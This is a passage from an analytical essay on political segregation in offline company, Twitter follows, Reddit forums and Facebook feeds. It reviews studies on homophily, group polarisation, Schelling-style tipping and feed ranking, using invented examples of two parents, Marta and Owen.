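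The online figure is harder to interpret, because two readers of the same website needn't read the same articles and almost never meet, whereas colleagues can disagree over lunch. The browsing data also cover only 2004 to 2009, before ranked feeds became a main route to news. In a 2008 Pew survey, 64% of people who read news online said they never used the portal pages that could carry customised news. The economists left twitter.com off their list because it didn't produce news itself. There was little of Owen's kind of sorting to measure, so they mostly compared self-selected reading with offline company, and found the reading more mixed.

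### Neighbours and the accounts people follow

Social media offers a closer comparison with offline acquaintance, because people there follow other people as well as outlets. In *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025) compared the two for about 950,000 American users of Twitter (now X). They matched Twitter users to a file of 180 million registered voters, keeping only people whose combination of first name, last name and city was unique in both. For each person matched, they calculated the share of the 1,000 nearest voters who belonged to the same party, estimating a neighbour's party where none was recorded.

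They then listed the accounts each person followed, estimated each account's politics from the politicians and political organisations it followed, and calculated the share on the person's own side. For the median Democrat, 71% of neighbours and 66% of followed accounts were fellow Democrats. For the median Republican, 57% of neighbours and 51% of followed accounts were fellow Republicans. In both parties, the like-minded share was therefore slightly higher among neighbours than among followed accounts, and the median Republican followed almost as many opponents as allies.

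These shares are not isolation indexes, though Brown and colleagues call them measures of isolation. A Democrat in a city that votes 80% Democratic would score about 0.80 even if everyone there lived at a random address. Some of the difference between the parties may therefore reflect how many Democrats live in big cities, rather than Democrats being choosier about their neighbours. The economist Thomas Schelling used a simple model to show that neighbourhoods can also separate when nobody wants much separation.

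Medians also don't show the most isolated people, whom critics of echo chambers worry about most. At the 90th percentile, Republicans were more isolated on Twitter than at home, and among the most isolated people in either party, nearly 90% of the accounts they followed were on their own side. Republicans over 60 were the only demographic group that was typically more isolated online. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this finding, but the abstract, results and discussion all state it as given here.) Republicans in the most densely populated areas and Democrats in the least populated ones had more allies online than nearby. They seem to have used Twitter as Marta used her forum, to find company that was scarce where they lived.

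People in mixed neighbourhoods also tended to follow a more mixed set of accounts. Brown and colleagues take this as a hint that segregation offline leads to segregation online. But a preference for like-minded company could equally explain both where people choose to live and whom they follow.

The weakest point in the comparison is that it treats equal shares of neighbours and followed accounts as equivalent. Someone living among 1,000 people in a tower block might recognise only twenty of them. To check whether neighbours are a guide to the people someone knows, the researchers surveyed 2,270 people and found that those who reported like-minded neighbours also reported like-minded friends and colleagues. That is reassuring about who gets the higher scores, but it can't show that a 60% share of neighbours brings as much contact with the other side as a 60% share of followed accounts. The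 matched users were also younger, more often male and more Democratic than the electorate.

More importantly for the comparison between Marta and Owen, people choose whom to follow. The study therefore compares one form of active sorting online with the sorting of American neighbourhoods, and leaves out the ranked feed. A user who follows 150 accounts on each side might still see mostly one side's posts if the system predicts more engagement with them, or if it fills gaps in the feed with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Owen follows nobody on the subject of schools, so he would have no score.

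### What talking to one another adds

Counting allies and opponents in a group doesn't show what happens when its members start talking. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. By the end, the liberals had become more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before, and the views of participants from the two cities were further apart.

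Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) found in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that opinions participants gave anonymously also became more extreme and more alike, which suggests that people were not just showing off to the others in the room.

Psychologists call this group polarisation, and they usually offer two explanations. One is that members of a like-minded group hear more new arguments for their view than against it. For example, the six members of a book club might all mildly favour home education and meet to discuss a memoir about it. Each arrives with two arguments for it and one against, all different from the others'. By the end, everyone has heard twelve arguments for and six against. The ratio is still two to one, but the lead has grown from one argument to six, so even an unbiased member has better grounds for feeling sure.

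The other explanation is social comparison. A member who thought of herself as the keenest discovers that three others are keener. She may move further in their direction to keep her place in the group or to be liked.

How worrying a feed is depends on which explanation matters more. TikTok can supply Owen with twelve arguments for home education as easily as a book club can. He may well hear fewer than six against, since people who make clips to persuade strangers have little reason to include their doubts. But he gets much less of the social comparison. He can see like counts and read comments, but nobody in his feed knows his views, and he has no reputation to protect. If polarisation comes mainly from arguments, a silent viewer's views should shift about as far as those of a club member who hears the same things. If it comes mainly from social comparison, they should shift less, and Marta's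 situation is more worrying than Owen's.

We can't tell from the Colorado results which of these explanations is right. The exercises also involved few people and brought together only those who already leaned the same way, so they don't show how far a mixed group would have moved. Ordinary clubs are often mixed. If nearly half of the strong partisans a typical liberal knows through associations are conservatives, most clubs will include someone who can supply the missing arguments, provided the subject comes up and that person is willing to speak.

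Sunstein (2009) is most concerned about groups that lack such a person. He argues that members who are separated from outsiders can discredit whatever outsiders know or believe, and then nothing interrupts the group's polarisation as they keep talking. He thinks terrorist networks often work this way, but he also applies group polarisation to everyday matters such as what people eat and where they live. His account fits closely with Nguyen's account of echo chambers, and it adds a way for one to form without a figure like Rush Limbaugh. The members of Marta's forum could start by comparing maths books and, just by talking sincerely with people who half agree with them, become convinced that teachers are lying.

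A short experiment also leaves out that members of a real club can choose whether to keep coming. If one of the six readers dislikes how the discussions are going, she can quit. The remaining five will then agree with each other even more, though none of them has changed her mind. She can also stay because she is fond of the others, and go on making arguments they would rather not hear.

### Chosen, assigned and inherited groups

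People often stay in a group despite its drawbacks. Ellemers, Spears and Doosje (2002) review research on the part of people's self-image that comes from the groups they belong to. They cite experiments in which participants stayed with an unsuccessful group although they were free to leave, and a study of sports players who personally took the blame when their team lost. Attachments like these can keep a disagreeing member in a group, which keeps the group more varied, but they can also keep someone in a group that is harming them.

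Choosing a group may make people more loyal to it, but this effect is hard to isolate because people who choose a group probably liked it beforehand. An experiment could address this by asking participants which group they want, placing each person in the group they asked for, and telling half of them that the placement was random. The two halves would then suit their groups equally well. If those who believed they had chosen were more willing to stay through a run of failures, the choice itself would have made them more loyal.

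Owen owes his feed no such loyalty, which makes it easier to leave but also gives people who disagree one less reason to stay and argue. A viewer who finds the home-education clips absurd swipes past them, and the system starts showing them to someone else.

People are very loyal to families they hardly chose, and whole societies have organised themselves around such loyalties. Under Dutch pillarisation, Catholics, Protestants and socialist workers each had their own pillar. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues add that many European countries had a strong party press until the first half of the twentieth century, so a reader's newspaper was often partisan even where society was less neatly divided.

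A girl born into the Catholic pillar in 1920 had no more say than Owen in how she was first sorted, but in most other respects she was closer to Marta. She knew which pillar she belonged to, and she knew that the Protestants down the road read a different newspaper, which might well give a different account of the same strike. She met other Catholics every week, and they would have noticed if she had joined the socialists. If she had left, she might have lost friends and some peace at home.

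The pillars also had leaders. In the political scientist Arend Lijphart's classic 1968 account, these leaders kept a divided country governable by bargaining with each other on behalf of their followers. It may be objectionable for a Catholic politician to speak for a child who never chose to be Catholic, but the arrangement at least gave other groups someone to negotiate with. Viewers grouped together by a feed have no leader who can negotiate for them.

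The pillars could also sort people far more thoroughly than Owen's feed does, since he has only lost touch with one side of an argument about schools. However, the Dutch evidence is weaker than the American. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues write that Catholics were "commonly assumed" to keep to Catholic papers and clubs, which is not a record of what they read.

### Whether online company displaces local company

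Online and offline company can compete for people's limited free time. Americans spent about an hour a day socialising with friends in 2004, the year Facebook started, and 34 minutes in 2019. In *Socializing Alone*, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2026) asked whether Facebook friendships with similar people in other places had contributed to declines like this.

They first scored how alike every pair of American counties was, using twelve characteristics that included race, education, income, age and voting. A county's *online homophily* is its average similarity to the other counties where its residents have Facebook friends, with more weight for counties where they have more friends. A correlation between this number and people's social lives would be hard to interpret, because residents who don't care for their neighbours might make friends elsewhere and stay at home in the evenings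 without either habit causing the other. The researchers therefore used a dispute between two companies, which had changed people's friendships for reasons unrelated to their character.

In Facebook's early years, a new user could enter their email login and see which of their contacts already had accounts. In November 2010 Google stopped letting Facebook import Gmail contacts, because Facebook would not share its data in return. People who used Yahoo or Hotmail could still import their contacts until April 2012, when Facebook removed the feature for everyone and relied on its own recommendations. For about seventeen months, two people who both used Gmail had more trouble finding each other than people who used another email service.

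The effect on a county depended on where else Gmail was popular. Suppose Gmail was common in a farming county and in several big cities, but rare in other farming counties. New Facebook users in that county would have missed out mainly on friends in the cities, and their networks would have tilted towards places like their own. If Gmail had been common in the other farming counties instead, their networks would have tilted towards the cities. The researchers calculated the size of this accidental effect for each county, and adjusted for the pattern of Gmail use before the quarrel.

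Counties with a larger push still had more homophilous friendships in 2016 and 2020. A push one standard deviation larger raised online homophily by about 0.31 standard deviations. It was also associated with 20% more visits to Facebook, 10% fewer visits to Twitter, Instagram and Reddit, and 24% more time on social media overall. People evidently found Facebook more attractive when their friends there came from places like their own.

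They also went to bars and restaurants less. Phone location data from 2019 show 6.7% fewer visits for each standard deviation of the push. Enikolopov and colleagues convert this into a drop of about 25% for each standard deviation of online homophily, but the larger figure holds only if the quarrel affected how often people went out solely by changing whom they befriended. Visits to live sports events and amusement parks also fell, while visits to churches didn't change and visits to gyms and golf facilities rose. People were making fewer of the trips on which they would normally talk to someone, rather than simply staying home more. Friendships between richer and poorer residents of the same county also became less common, though the measure of these friendships comes partly from Facebook.

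The political results are more surprising. If like-minded company makes people more extreme, as it did in Colorado, then counties with more homophilous networks should have become more one-sided. The researchers measured this by the chance that two randomly chosen voters in a county support the same party. If *r* is the Republican share of the vote, that chance is

1 − 2*r*(1 − *r*)

which gives 58% in a county that votes 70% Republican and 52% in one that votes 60% Republican. By 2020, a push one standard deviation larger had lowered this measure by 0.24 standard deviations. There was no such effect in any presidential election from 2000 to 2012. Residents also became less likely to call themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans.

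Enikolopov and colleagues suggest that people who spend less time with their neighbours are less influenced by their neighbours' politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that face-to-face company is more segregated than online news, so replacing some of that company with Facebook could make people less partisan even when their Facebook friends are fairly similar to them. Marta's forum might also make her less partisan if it took up the evenings she used to spend with friends who shared her politics, though she would lose those friends.

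One important gap is that the study measures how similar places are, not how similar friends are. If two conservatives in different college towns are friends, the measure records a tie between two liberal places. County averages also can't show whether the people who gained similar friends were the same people who stopped going to bars. But the timing supports the main finding. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the pattern of email use from before the quarrel, they found no significant effects, as one would expect if the quarrel was the cause.

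The episode also shows that a small inconvenience can alter the friendships people choose for themselves. Nobody was sorted against their will, and everyone on Facebook could still search for a missing friend by name. But seventeen months without a convenient button changed the geographic pattern of Americans' online friendships, and the effect was still measurable eight years later.

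## Online forums

Nearly everyone on a forum can end up agreeing without the members having wanted it that way. Marta's forum might have begun with equal numbers of parents who hoped to send their children back to school and parents who had given up on schools for good. If the hopeful parents have almost vanished three years later, perhaps each of them left after one discouraging evening when nobody agreed with them, rather than being driven out by the others. Every departure would have made such an evening more likely for the hopeful parents who remained.

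### How leaving alone can sort a forum

Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods separate, in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), works in a similar way. He scattered two kinds of counter at random over a board of 13 by 16 squares, leaving some empty. Each counter stood for a person who wanted at least half of their neighbours in the eight surrounding squares to be of the same kind. He moved each discontented person to the nearest empty square that would satisfy them. A move could make other people discontented, so he kept going until nobody wanted to move. At the start, about half of the average person's neighbours were of the same kind. In one run this rose to four-fifths for one kind and five-sixths for the other, though nobody required more than half.

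Later accounts often give an even lower figure. According to *Emergence* (2025), a preference for 30% similar neighbours is enough to produce segregation. But in Schelling's own results, segregation was slight when people demanded that about a third of their neighbours be similar, and became striking when they demanded half.

Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, replaced the board with online communities. His simulation puts 100 agents into 20 communities at random and gives each agent one of two fixed opinions. At each step, the program picks an agent and draws ten contacts at random from that agent's community. If the share of contacts with the same opinion as the agent is at or below a threshold, the agent moves to another community chosen at random. There is no ranking algorithm, and the agents don't look for a community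 that agrees with them.

In an evenly mixed community, each contact has an independent one-in-two chance of agreeing with the agent. The chance that none of the ten agrees is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. There are ten ways for exactly one to agree, so the chance that at most one does is 11/1024, or about 1.1%. If the threshold is below 0.1, an agent leaves only when nobody agrees. At 0.1, an agent with one like-minded contact also leaves, which makes leaving eleven times as likely. The chance rises in steps because the share of ten contacts who agree can only change in tenths.

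A run lasts 100,000 steps, which gives each agent about 1,000 turns. An agent who spent the whole run in evenly mixed communities would leave about once at the lower probability and about eleven times at the higher one. Each departure also makes the next more likely. The same formula gives the chance of leaving on any one turn as an agent's side shrinks:

| Share of the community that agrees with the agent | Chance of leaving, threshold just under 0.1 | Chance of leaving, threshold 0.1 |
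|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 73.6% |

With a threshold of 0.1, a member of a 40% minority is about 28 times as likely to leave as a member of the 60% majority. Newcomers of both kinds keep arriving, but those who join the minority soon leave.

The simulated communities stayed mixed at very low thresholds, but became almost completely sorted once the threshold passed about 0.1. At 0.2, complete sorting often took only a few steps. Törnberg contrasts this with a tipping point of about 0.3 in the spatial model. The difference is partly because his agents judge a community by a fresh random sample each time, so a member of a perfectly balanced group will occasionally draw a sample with too few similar people and leave. Schelling noted that if both kinds of people can tolerate being as little as 25% of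 a group, and know its true make-up, any mixture between 25% and 75% will survive.

The contrast with 0.3 is still somewhat exaggerated. An agent with a threshold of 0.1 leaves when one contact in ten agrees and stays only if at least two do, so it effectively requires 20% agreement. The communities are also tiny, with five members on average. Most agents can't meet ten different people, and chance alone gives more than a third of five-member groups a split of 4–1 or 5–0. A large, evenly divided forum should hold together better. Run length also matters, since Törnberg notes that the simulation doesn't necessarily settle within 100,000 steps. Below the threshold, the same feedback operates more slowly, so longer runs might tip at lower values.

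### What the simulation supports

The paper's title overstates what its model shows. Törnberg writes that a "weak homophily preference" governs the decision to move, and without it nobody would move. He shows that people who choose to leave only because they dislike being almost alone can produce communities more uniform than any of them wanted. Someone who joined Marta's forum after the hopeful parents had left would be in a similar position to someone who follows old classmates and finds that most of them vote the same way.

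In his discussion, he also suggests that algorithmic filtering could keep communities mixed, though he did not simulate this. If a platform showed members more posts from people like themselves, fewer would feel outnumbered and leave. The table above shows why this is plausible. With a threshold of 0.1, a member of a 30% minority has a 14.9% chance of leaving on each turn. If a filter made half of that member's contacts like-minded, the chance would fall to 1.1%. But the filter would do this by hiding some of the majority's posts from the minority, so the two sides would hear less from each other even though the membership stayed mixed. A simulation would have to measure both effects to show whether the filter had preserved anything worthwhile.

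Törnberg doesn't expect this kind of tipping where people follow individual accounts, as on X or Bluesky. If Marta unfollows someone on X, her own feed changes, but that person's other followers still see the same posts and have no new reason to leave. If she leaves a forum, everyone who remains stops hearing from her. He concludes that follower networks are unlikely to become more uniform than their users want. This seems right about whom people follow, though a platform's ranking could still narrow what they see.

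Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, warn that simulations of this type rest on stylised assumptions and are often left unvalidated. Törnberg doesn't fit his model to data from any forum, and he acknowledges that real users belong to many groups and care about many issues. Finding out whether forums tip in this way requires records of what people did.

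### Reddit's communities

Reddit is useful for studying chosen communities because it consists of thousands of separate forums, called subreddits, and for most of its history it recommended little on the basis of users' past behaviour. In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) analysed 5.1 billion comments made in Reddit's 10,006 largest communities between 2005 and 2018. They ignored the content of the comments and treated two communities as similar if similar people commented in both. To place communities on a political scale, they started from the difference between r/democrats and r/Conservative, added nine similar pairs, and scored every other community by how closely its commenters resembled those at each end.

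The sorting was strong but far from complete. The most left-wing communities hosted 8% of Reddit's political discussion, but people who commented in them made an average of 44% of their political comments there. For the most right-wing communities, the figures were 16% and 62%. These people evidently sought out their own side without much help from an algorithm.

Reddit's political discussion then became much more extreme around the 2016 American election. The share that took place in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016, entirely because of changes on the right. Few individual users moved far towards an extreme. Before 2016, 1.9% to 3.3% of users shifted by at least one standard deviation in that direction over twelve months, and even in November 2016 the figure was only 11.3%. People who were new to Reddit, or new to its political communities,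 wrote 38% of political comments in 2016. The overall increase was 2.17 times what it would have been if these newcomers had arrived no more polarised than the previous year's average.

This looks unlike Törnberg's simulation, in which nobody new arrives and there are no elections. However, Waller and Anderson gave each community one political score for the whole fourteen years, so the score wouldn't show if a mixed subreddit gradually lost its minority. Their results establish that people sorted themselves into partisan forums, but not whether mixed forums tipped.

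A direct test would follow the minority in each forum and see whether one member's departure made the others more likely to leave. The most informative departures would be those for reasons unrelated to the forum, such as when people deleted their Reddit accounts. If the remaining members then left sooner than similar people in forums where nobody had left, the feedback would be real. If they left only after elections or quarrels, outside events would be a better explanation.

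Some minorities stay in a forum and argue. De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021), in *No echo in the chambers of political interactions on Reddit*, studied 31,218 people who commented on r/politics in 2016 and had also posted in a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. The two camps replied to each other more often than they would have if people had ignored politics when choosing whom to answer. Other users gave Clinton supporters' comments much higher scores on average, but 27,012 Trump supporters commented there anyway. They may have put up with being unpopular because they could go back to r/The_Donald, whereas a simulated agent belongs to only one community at a time.

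Replies between the camps were also more negative in tone than replies within them, so this contact may not have softened anyone's views. Some people seem to enjoy disagreement for its own sake. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies 124 Reddit users as "Disagreers", who often post a disagreeing reply without waiting for an answer. None of them were in r/memes, r/teenagers or r/Minecraft.

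### One study cited for opposite conclusions

Törnberg says his expectations about follower networks match evidence that people interact with a wider mix of people on Twitter than on group-based platforms such as Reddit. He cites two studies, one of which is *The echo chamber effect on social media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2021). But *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study as evidence that Facebook is more segregated than Reddit.

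Cinelli and colleagues compared each user's leaning with the average leaning of the people that user was connected to. They estimated leanings from the news sites users linked to on Twitter, Reddit and Gab (a lightly moderated network popular with the American right), and from users' likes on Facebook pages for or against vaccination. Two users counted as connected if one followed the other on Twitter, if one replied to the other on Reddit, or if both commented on the same post on Facebook or Gab.

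On Facebook and Twitter, users fell into opposing camps and were mostly connected to their own side. Reddit users formed a single left-leaning cluster, and Gab users a single right-leaning one. In simulations of how a message would spread through these connections, messages on Facebook and Twitter mainly reached people who leaned the same way as the sender. On Reddit and Gab, the sender's leaning made no difference to the average leaning of the people reached.

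A single cluster can mean that everybody talks to everybody, or that the people who would have formed a second cluster are somewhere else. Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they may be observing "the dynamic inside a single echo chamber". On Reddit, they analysed three subreddits (politics, the_donald and News) separately, so they couldn't detect whether Trump's supporters and opponents avoid each other by using different subreddits. They could also estimate a leaning for only 15% to 20% of the Reddit users, compared with at least 90% of the Twitter users.

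Fraxanet and colleagues are therefore closer to the published finding. When the study compared news on Facebook and Reddit, users split into separate groups on Facebook but not on Reddit. Törnberg could reply that a forum whose minority has left would also look like one lopsided cluster. We can't tell from either reading which platform gives a typical user more varied company, since that depends on everything the user reads there. Waller and Anderson followed people from one subreddit to another, so their figures are more useful for this question.

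### Leaving a whole platform

Törnberg acknowledges that a follower network could tip if people abandoned whole sections of it together. Leaving the platform comes close to that. Someone who quits X for Bluesky disappears from all their followers' feeds at once, and if most of those followers shared their politics, each of them then finds X a little less friendly.

In *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026) looked for sorting on this scale in the links to news sites that people shared during the American elections of 2020 and 2024. On Twitter, the combined share of left-leaning and centre-left sites fell from 64% to 44% between the two elections. By 2024 Bluesky was strongly left-leaning, and Truth Social, the network Trump's company launched in 2022, was far to the right. The combined users of Twitter and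 Bluesky in 2024 had a similar spread of politics to Twitter's users in 2020. Twitter's most popular news sources in 2020 were more like Bluesky's in 2024 than Twitter's that year.

This seems to have happened mainly because different people were using Twitter, as on Reddit in 2016, rather than because individual users moved to the right. Among 6,786 people who posted there in both election years, 96% of those who leaned left in 2020 still did in 2024, and 87% of those who leaned right still did. However, that sample includes only people who kept posting on Twitter, and Di Martino and colleagues didn't track anyone from one platform to another. They also collected the two years' data in different ways, and make no strong claim about what caused the change.

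*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) tracked 206,898 individual academics on Twitter. Those who expressed political opinions were more likely to move to Bluesky, even after the analysis allowed for other differences between them. This fits with people moving to find like-minded company, but the study measured only whether the academics discussed politics, not which side they were on.

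People also had other reasons to move. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) connects the surge of activity there with several events, including the end of Bluesky's invitation-only period, Brazil's ban on X from August to October 2024, and the American election that November. Brazilians who joined during the ban hadn't necessarily felt outnumbered on X. Bluesky also already leaned left before it opened to the public. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) puts 74.61% of the users who regularly shared news links left of centre, and finds no significant difference between the periods before and after the opening.

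In the simulation, an agent who leaves a community lands in a random one, whereas people leaving X knew roughly what kind of people they would find on Bluesky. Sorting between platforms is therefore more like Marta's decision to look for a forum than like an accidental cascade, although X's ranking of posts may have helped make the site feel hostile.

### Rules, moderators and complaints

Most subreddits have published rules and volunteer moderators, who can remove posts and ban users. Members can reply to one another's comments and vote them up or down. Some forums are uniform because the moderators insist on it. Under its rules in 2016, r/The_Donald was for "Trump Supporters Only" and dissenters would be removed. That rule silenced more disagreement than discouraging replies and downvotes would have, but visitors could also tell from it whose opinions were missing. An algorithmic feed can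 leave out opinions without a published rule, so its users get no such warning.

Because a forum has a name and a membership, a platform can also close it. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) studies r/exredpill, a subreddit for people leaving "red pill" communities, which are hostile to feminism, after Reddit banned some of the fringe forums its members came from. The number of users migrating there rose by an estimated 95% after one ban and 23% after another, with wide margins of error. Some of those users may have come to argue rather than to recover, but the subreddit gave them a place to get help from members who knew from experience what leaving involved.

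Members who dislike how a forum is run can complain or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, compared the two in 316 subreddits that had a public quarrel involving their moderators. They measured voice by the number of negative comments about moderators per day, and exit by the share of regular posters who stopped posting for at least three weeks. They then checked whether the rules or the moderation team changed during periods that averaged 37 days.

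In an otherwise typical subreddit, the estimated chance of a new rule or moderator rose from 22% with 0.10 complaints a day to 38% with 1.23. The chance was almost the same whether no regular posters left (32%) or 2.2% of them did (33%). The link between complaints and change was also no stronger when more people were leaving. Smith and Hill suggest that moderators can learn from a complaint what is wrong, while a member who goes quiet may just be busy or, on a sports forum, waiting for the new season.

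The study can't show that complaining works, because an unpopular new rule may have caused the complaints, and a rule that punishes critics counts as a change just as one that satisfies them does. The measure of exit is also rough, because it includes people the moderators banned. Still, if moderators seldom respond to silent departures, they may not notice that a forum is losing its minority until few people in that minority are left to complain. The hopeful parents on Marta's forum would have had a better chance of keeping it mixed if they had started a thread about feeling outnumbered before they left.

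On a ranked feed, leaving has more effect than complaining. Owen can change what he sees next by swiping away from a clip, even if his reason has nothing to do with the clip. No moderator will read his objections to the feed as a whole. If he posts them under a clip, a system that treats comments as a sign of interest may show him more clips like it.

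## Facebook during the 2020 US election

A Facebook feed can include posts from a cousin, an old classmate, a newspaper and a group for home-educating parents. The user knows the cousin through family and the classmate through school, but chose to follow the newspaper and join the group. Facebook then ranks the posts. Because family and school ties, chosen sources and ranking all shape the same feed, researchers with access to Facebook's data can try to measure how much each contributes to political segregation.

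The largest attempt was the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which outside academics worked with employees of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta could not block the results but was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the project, thought this had affected the researchers' independence, though he also called the studies rigorous.

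### Friends, ranking and clicks

Researchers at Facebook had already tried to separate these influences in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), which studied 10.1 million American users over six months. They compared the political news that users' friends shared, what the feed showed of it, and what users clicked on. News from the other side made up a smaller share of the feed than of friends' posts, and a still smaller share of clicks. The ranking filtered out some of this news, but friendships and clicks filtered out more. When it announced the results, Facebook (2015) described the feed as only "slightly more aligned" with users' own politics.

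The study covered only people who had described themselves on Facebook as liberal or conservative, a small minority of active adult users (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). These people may choose friends and click on links differently from other users, so the results may not hold for people who have never mentioned politics on their profiles.

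The stages are also hard to separate. Ranking depends partly on past clicks, so if a user ignores the other side's links this month, the feed may contain fewer of them next month, and the study would attribute that drop to ranking. Facebook also suggests friends, so some of the narrowing that the study attributed to friendship may have begun with an algorithm. Solomon Messing, one of the three researchers, acknowledges the problem of friend suggestions in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*.

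González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the exercise without relying on what users said about themselves. Facebook's software estimated the politics of 208 million American adults on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The researchers counted people at 0.35 or below as liberal and people at 0.65 or above as conservative. They examined 640,000 links to political news on 35,000 websites. Users had shared each link more than 100 times between September 2020 and the start of February 2021. Each link had three audiences: people who could have seen it in their feeds, people who did see it, and people who clicked on, commented on, reacted to or shared it.

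When the researchers grouped the links by website, the isolation index for the people who saw them stayed around 35. Segregation was lower among people who could have seen the links and higher among those who engaged with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro's index was 7.5 for online news in 2009 and 30.3 for the people Americans trusted. David Lazer, a lead researcher on the Facebook study, explains in Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that earlier studies mostly looked at website visits rather than what people see on social media.

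The comparison is loose, though, because Gentzkow and Shapiro counted visits to news sites whatever people read there, while the Facebook figure covers only links to political news. Those links made up 3.9% of what users saw, so a liberal and a conservative could score as highly segregated even if most of what they saw on Facebook was similar.

Conservatives were also more isolated than liberals, as far more links had an almost exclusively conservative audience than an almost exclusively liberal one. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, 97% of the links that Meta's fact-checking partners rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers, though these were a very small proportion of all links.

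### Why Pages and Groups were more segregated than friends

News from Pages, which users follow, and from Groups, which they join, had more segregated audiences than news from friends. Lazer offers this explanation: "Friends you may disagree with politically, but they are still your friends." Someone who dislikes a cousin's views on immigration may stay friends with the cousin on Facebook to keep the peace, but has no such reason to follow a Page that posts the same views.

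González-Bailón and colleagues add that Pages and Groups can easily collect material from established news outlets. A Group for conservatives might post every *New York Times* column that criticises the Democrats and nothing else from the paper. A friend is less likely to choose articles so systematically. The Group's members would be reading a newspaper with a largely liberal audience without seeing anything they disagreed with.

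On Facebook, the connections that people chose most deliberately sorted them more than those they made less deliberately. If following a political Page is more like choosing a trusted friend than joining a club, this is consistent with the survey of offline company, in which Americans' trusted friends were more segregated than their clubs.

But the data exaggerate how segregated Groups are in general, because they include a Group only when someone posts political news there. A gardening group that never mentions an election is left out, however mixed its members are. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that Facebook's data scientists found that some groups, often hobby groups, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively, while others seemed to encourage members to fight, spread falsehoods or demonise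 outsiders.

### Whether ranking added to the segregation

González-Bailón and colleagues conclude that liberals and conservatives were more segregated in what the feed showed them than in what they could have seen, which suggests that ranking pushed them further apart. But Messing argues that this difference appears only when researchers group links by website, not when they look at each link separately.

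An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every conservative's feed could show a link to a conservative website and a link to a conservative YouTube video, while every liberal's feed could show a link to a liberal website and a link to a liberal YouTube video. No link has a mixed audience, so the isolation index for individual links is 100. But when links are grouped by website, YouTube's audience is half conservative. Conservatives' average exposure to conservatives is therefore 75%, liberals' is 25%, and the index is only 50. If the ranking leaves out all the YouTube links, the index by website rises to 100, even though nobody has lost a link that the other side could also see.

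Messing suggests that Facebook's ranking may have favoured its own videos over YouTube's, or demoted partisan posts from mixed sites as spam or misinformation. González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that grouping links by website probably understates segregation, and they note in a chart caption that part of the increase is visible only in the website figures. For individual links, Messing reports that ranking slightly increased segregation among those from friends and Pages but reduced it among those from Groups, and that the changes cancelled out on average. Messing used to work for Facebook, but the argument rests on González-Bailón and colleagues' figures and seems right. Most of the segregation was present before Facebook ranked the posts.

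Ranking also seems to have shown both liberals and conservatives more liberal material than their connections would have supplied, which gave conservatives more contact with the other side and liberals less. Messing thinks this may be because conservative posts more often broke Facebook's rules, or came close enough for the company to demote them.

These figures don't measure the content of the linked articles. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025) imagine a country where people read only about local politics, liberals and conservatives live in different towns, and every article is moderate. The segregation index would be at its maximum, even though nobody would read anything slanted. They therefore trained a language model on more than 4,400 articles that human raters had scored from very left-wing to very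 right-wing, and used it to score about a million news articles from 2019.

The gap in slant between the average article Republicans read on Facebook and the average one Democrats read was as large as the gap between the *Washington Times*, a conservative newspaper, and the *Washington Post*. It was 2.4 times the gap for news people reached through search engines. What appeared in people's feeds accounted for 82% of the Facebook gap, and their choice of what to read from the feed accounted for the other 18%.

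That 82% reflects who people's friends were and which Pages they followed, as well as ranking. Braghieri and colleagues roughly estimate that if feeds simply reproduced the articles friends shared, the difference between Republicans' and Democrats' feeds would be about 59% of its actual size. The other 41% could come from Pages, Groups or ranking, which the calculation can't separate.

In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) examined 130,448 popular links from 2017 to 2022 and found that extra shares brought a smaller increase in views when a link's audience was intensely partisan. If ranking simply favoured partisan news, widely shared partisan links should have reached especially large audiences. Ranking may have held such links back. Another possibility is that intense partisans tend to be friends with each other, so that each new share reached many people who had already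 seen the link.

### Three months with a different feed

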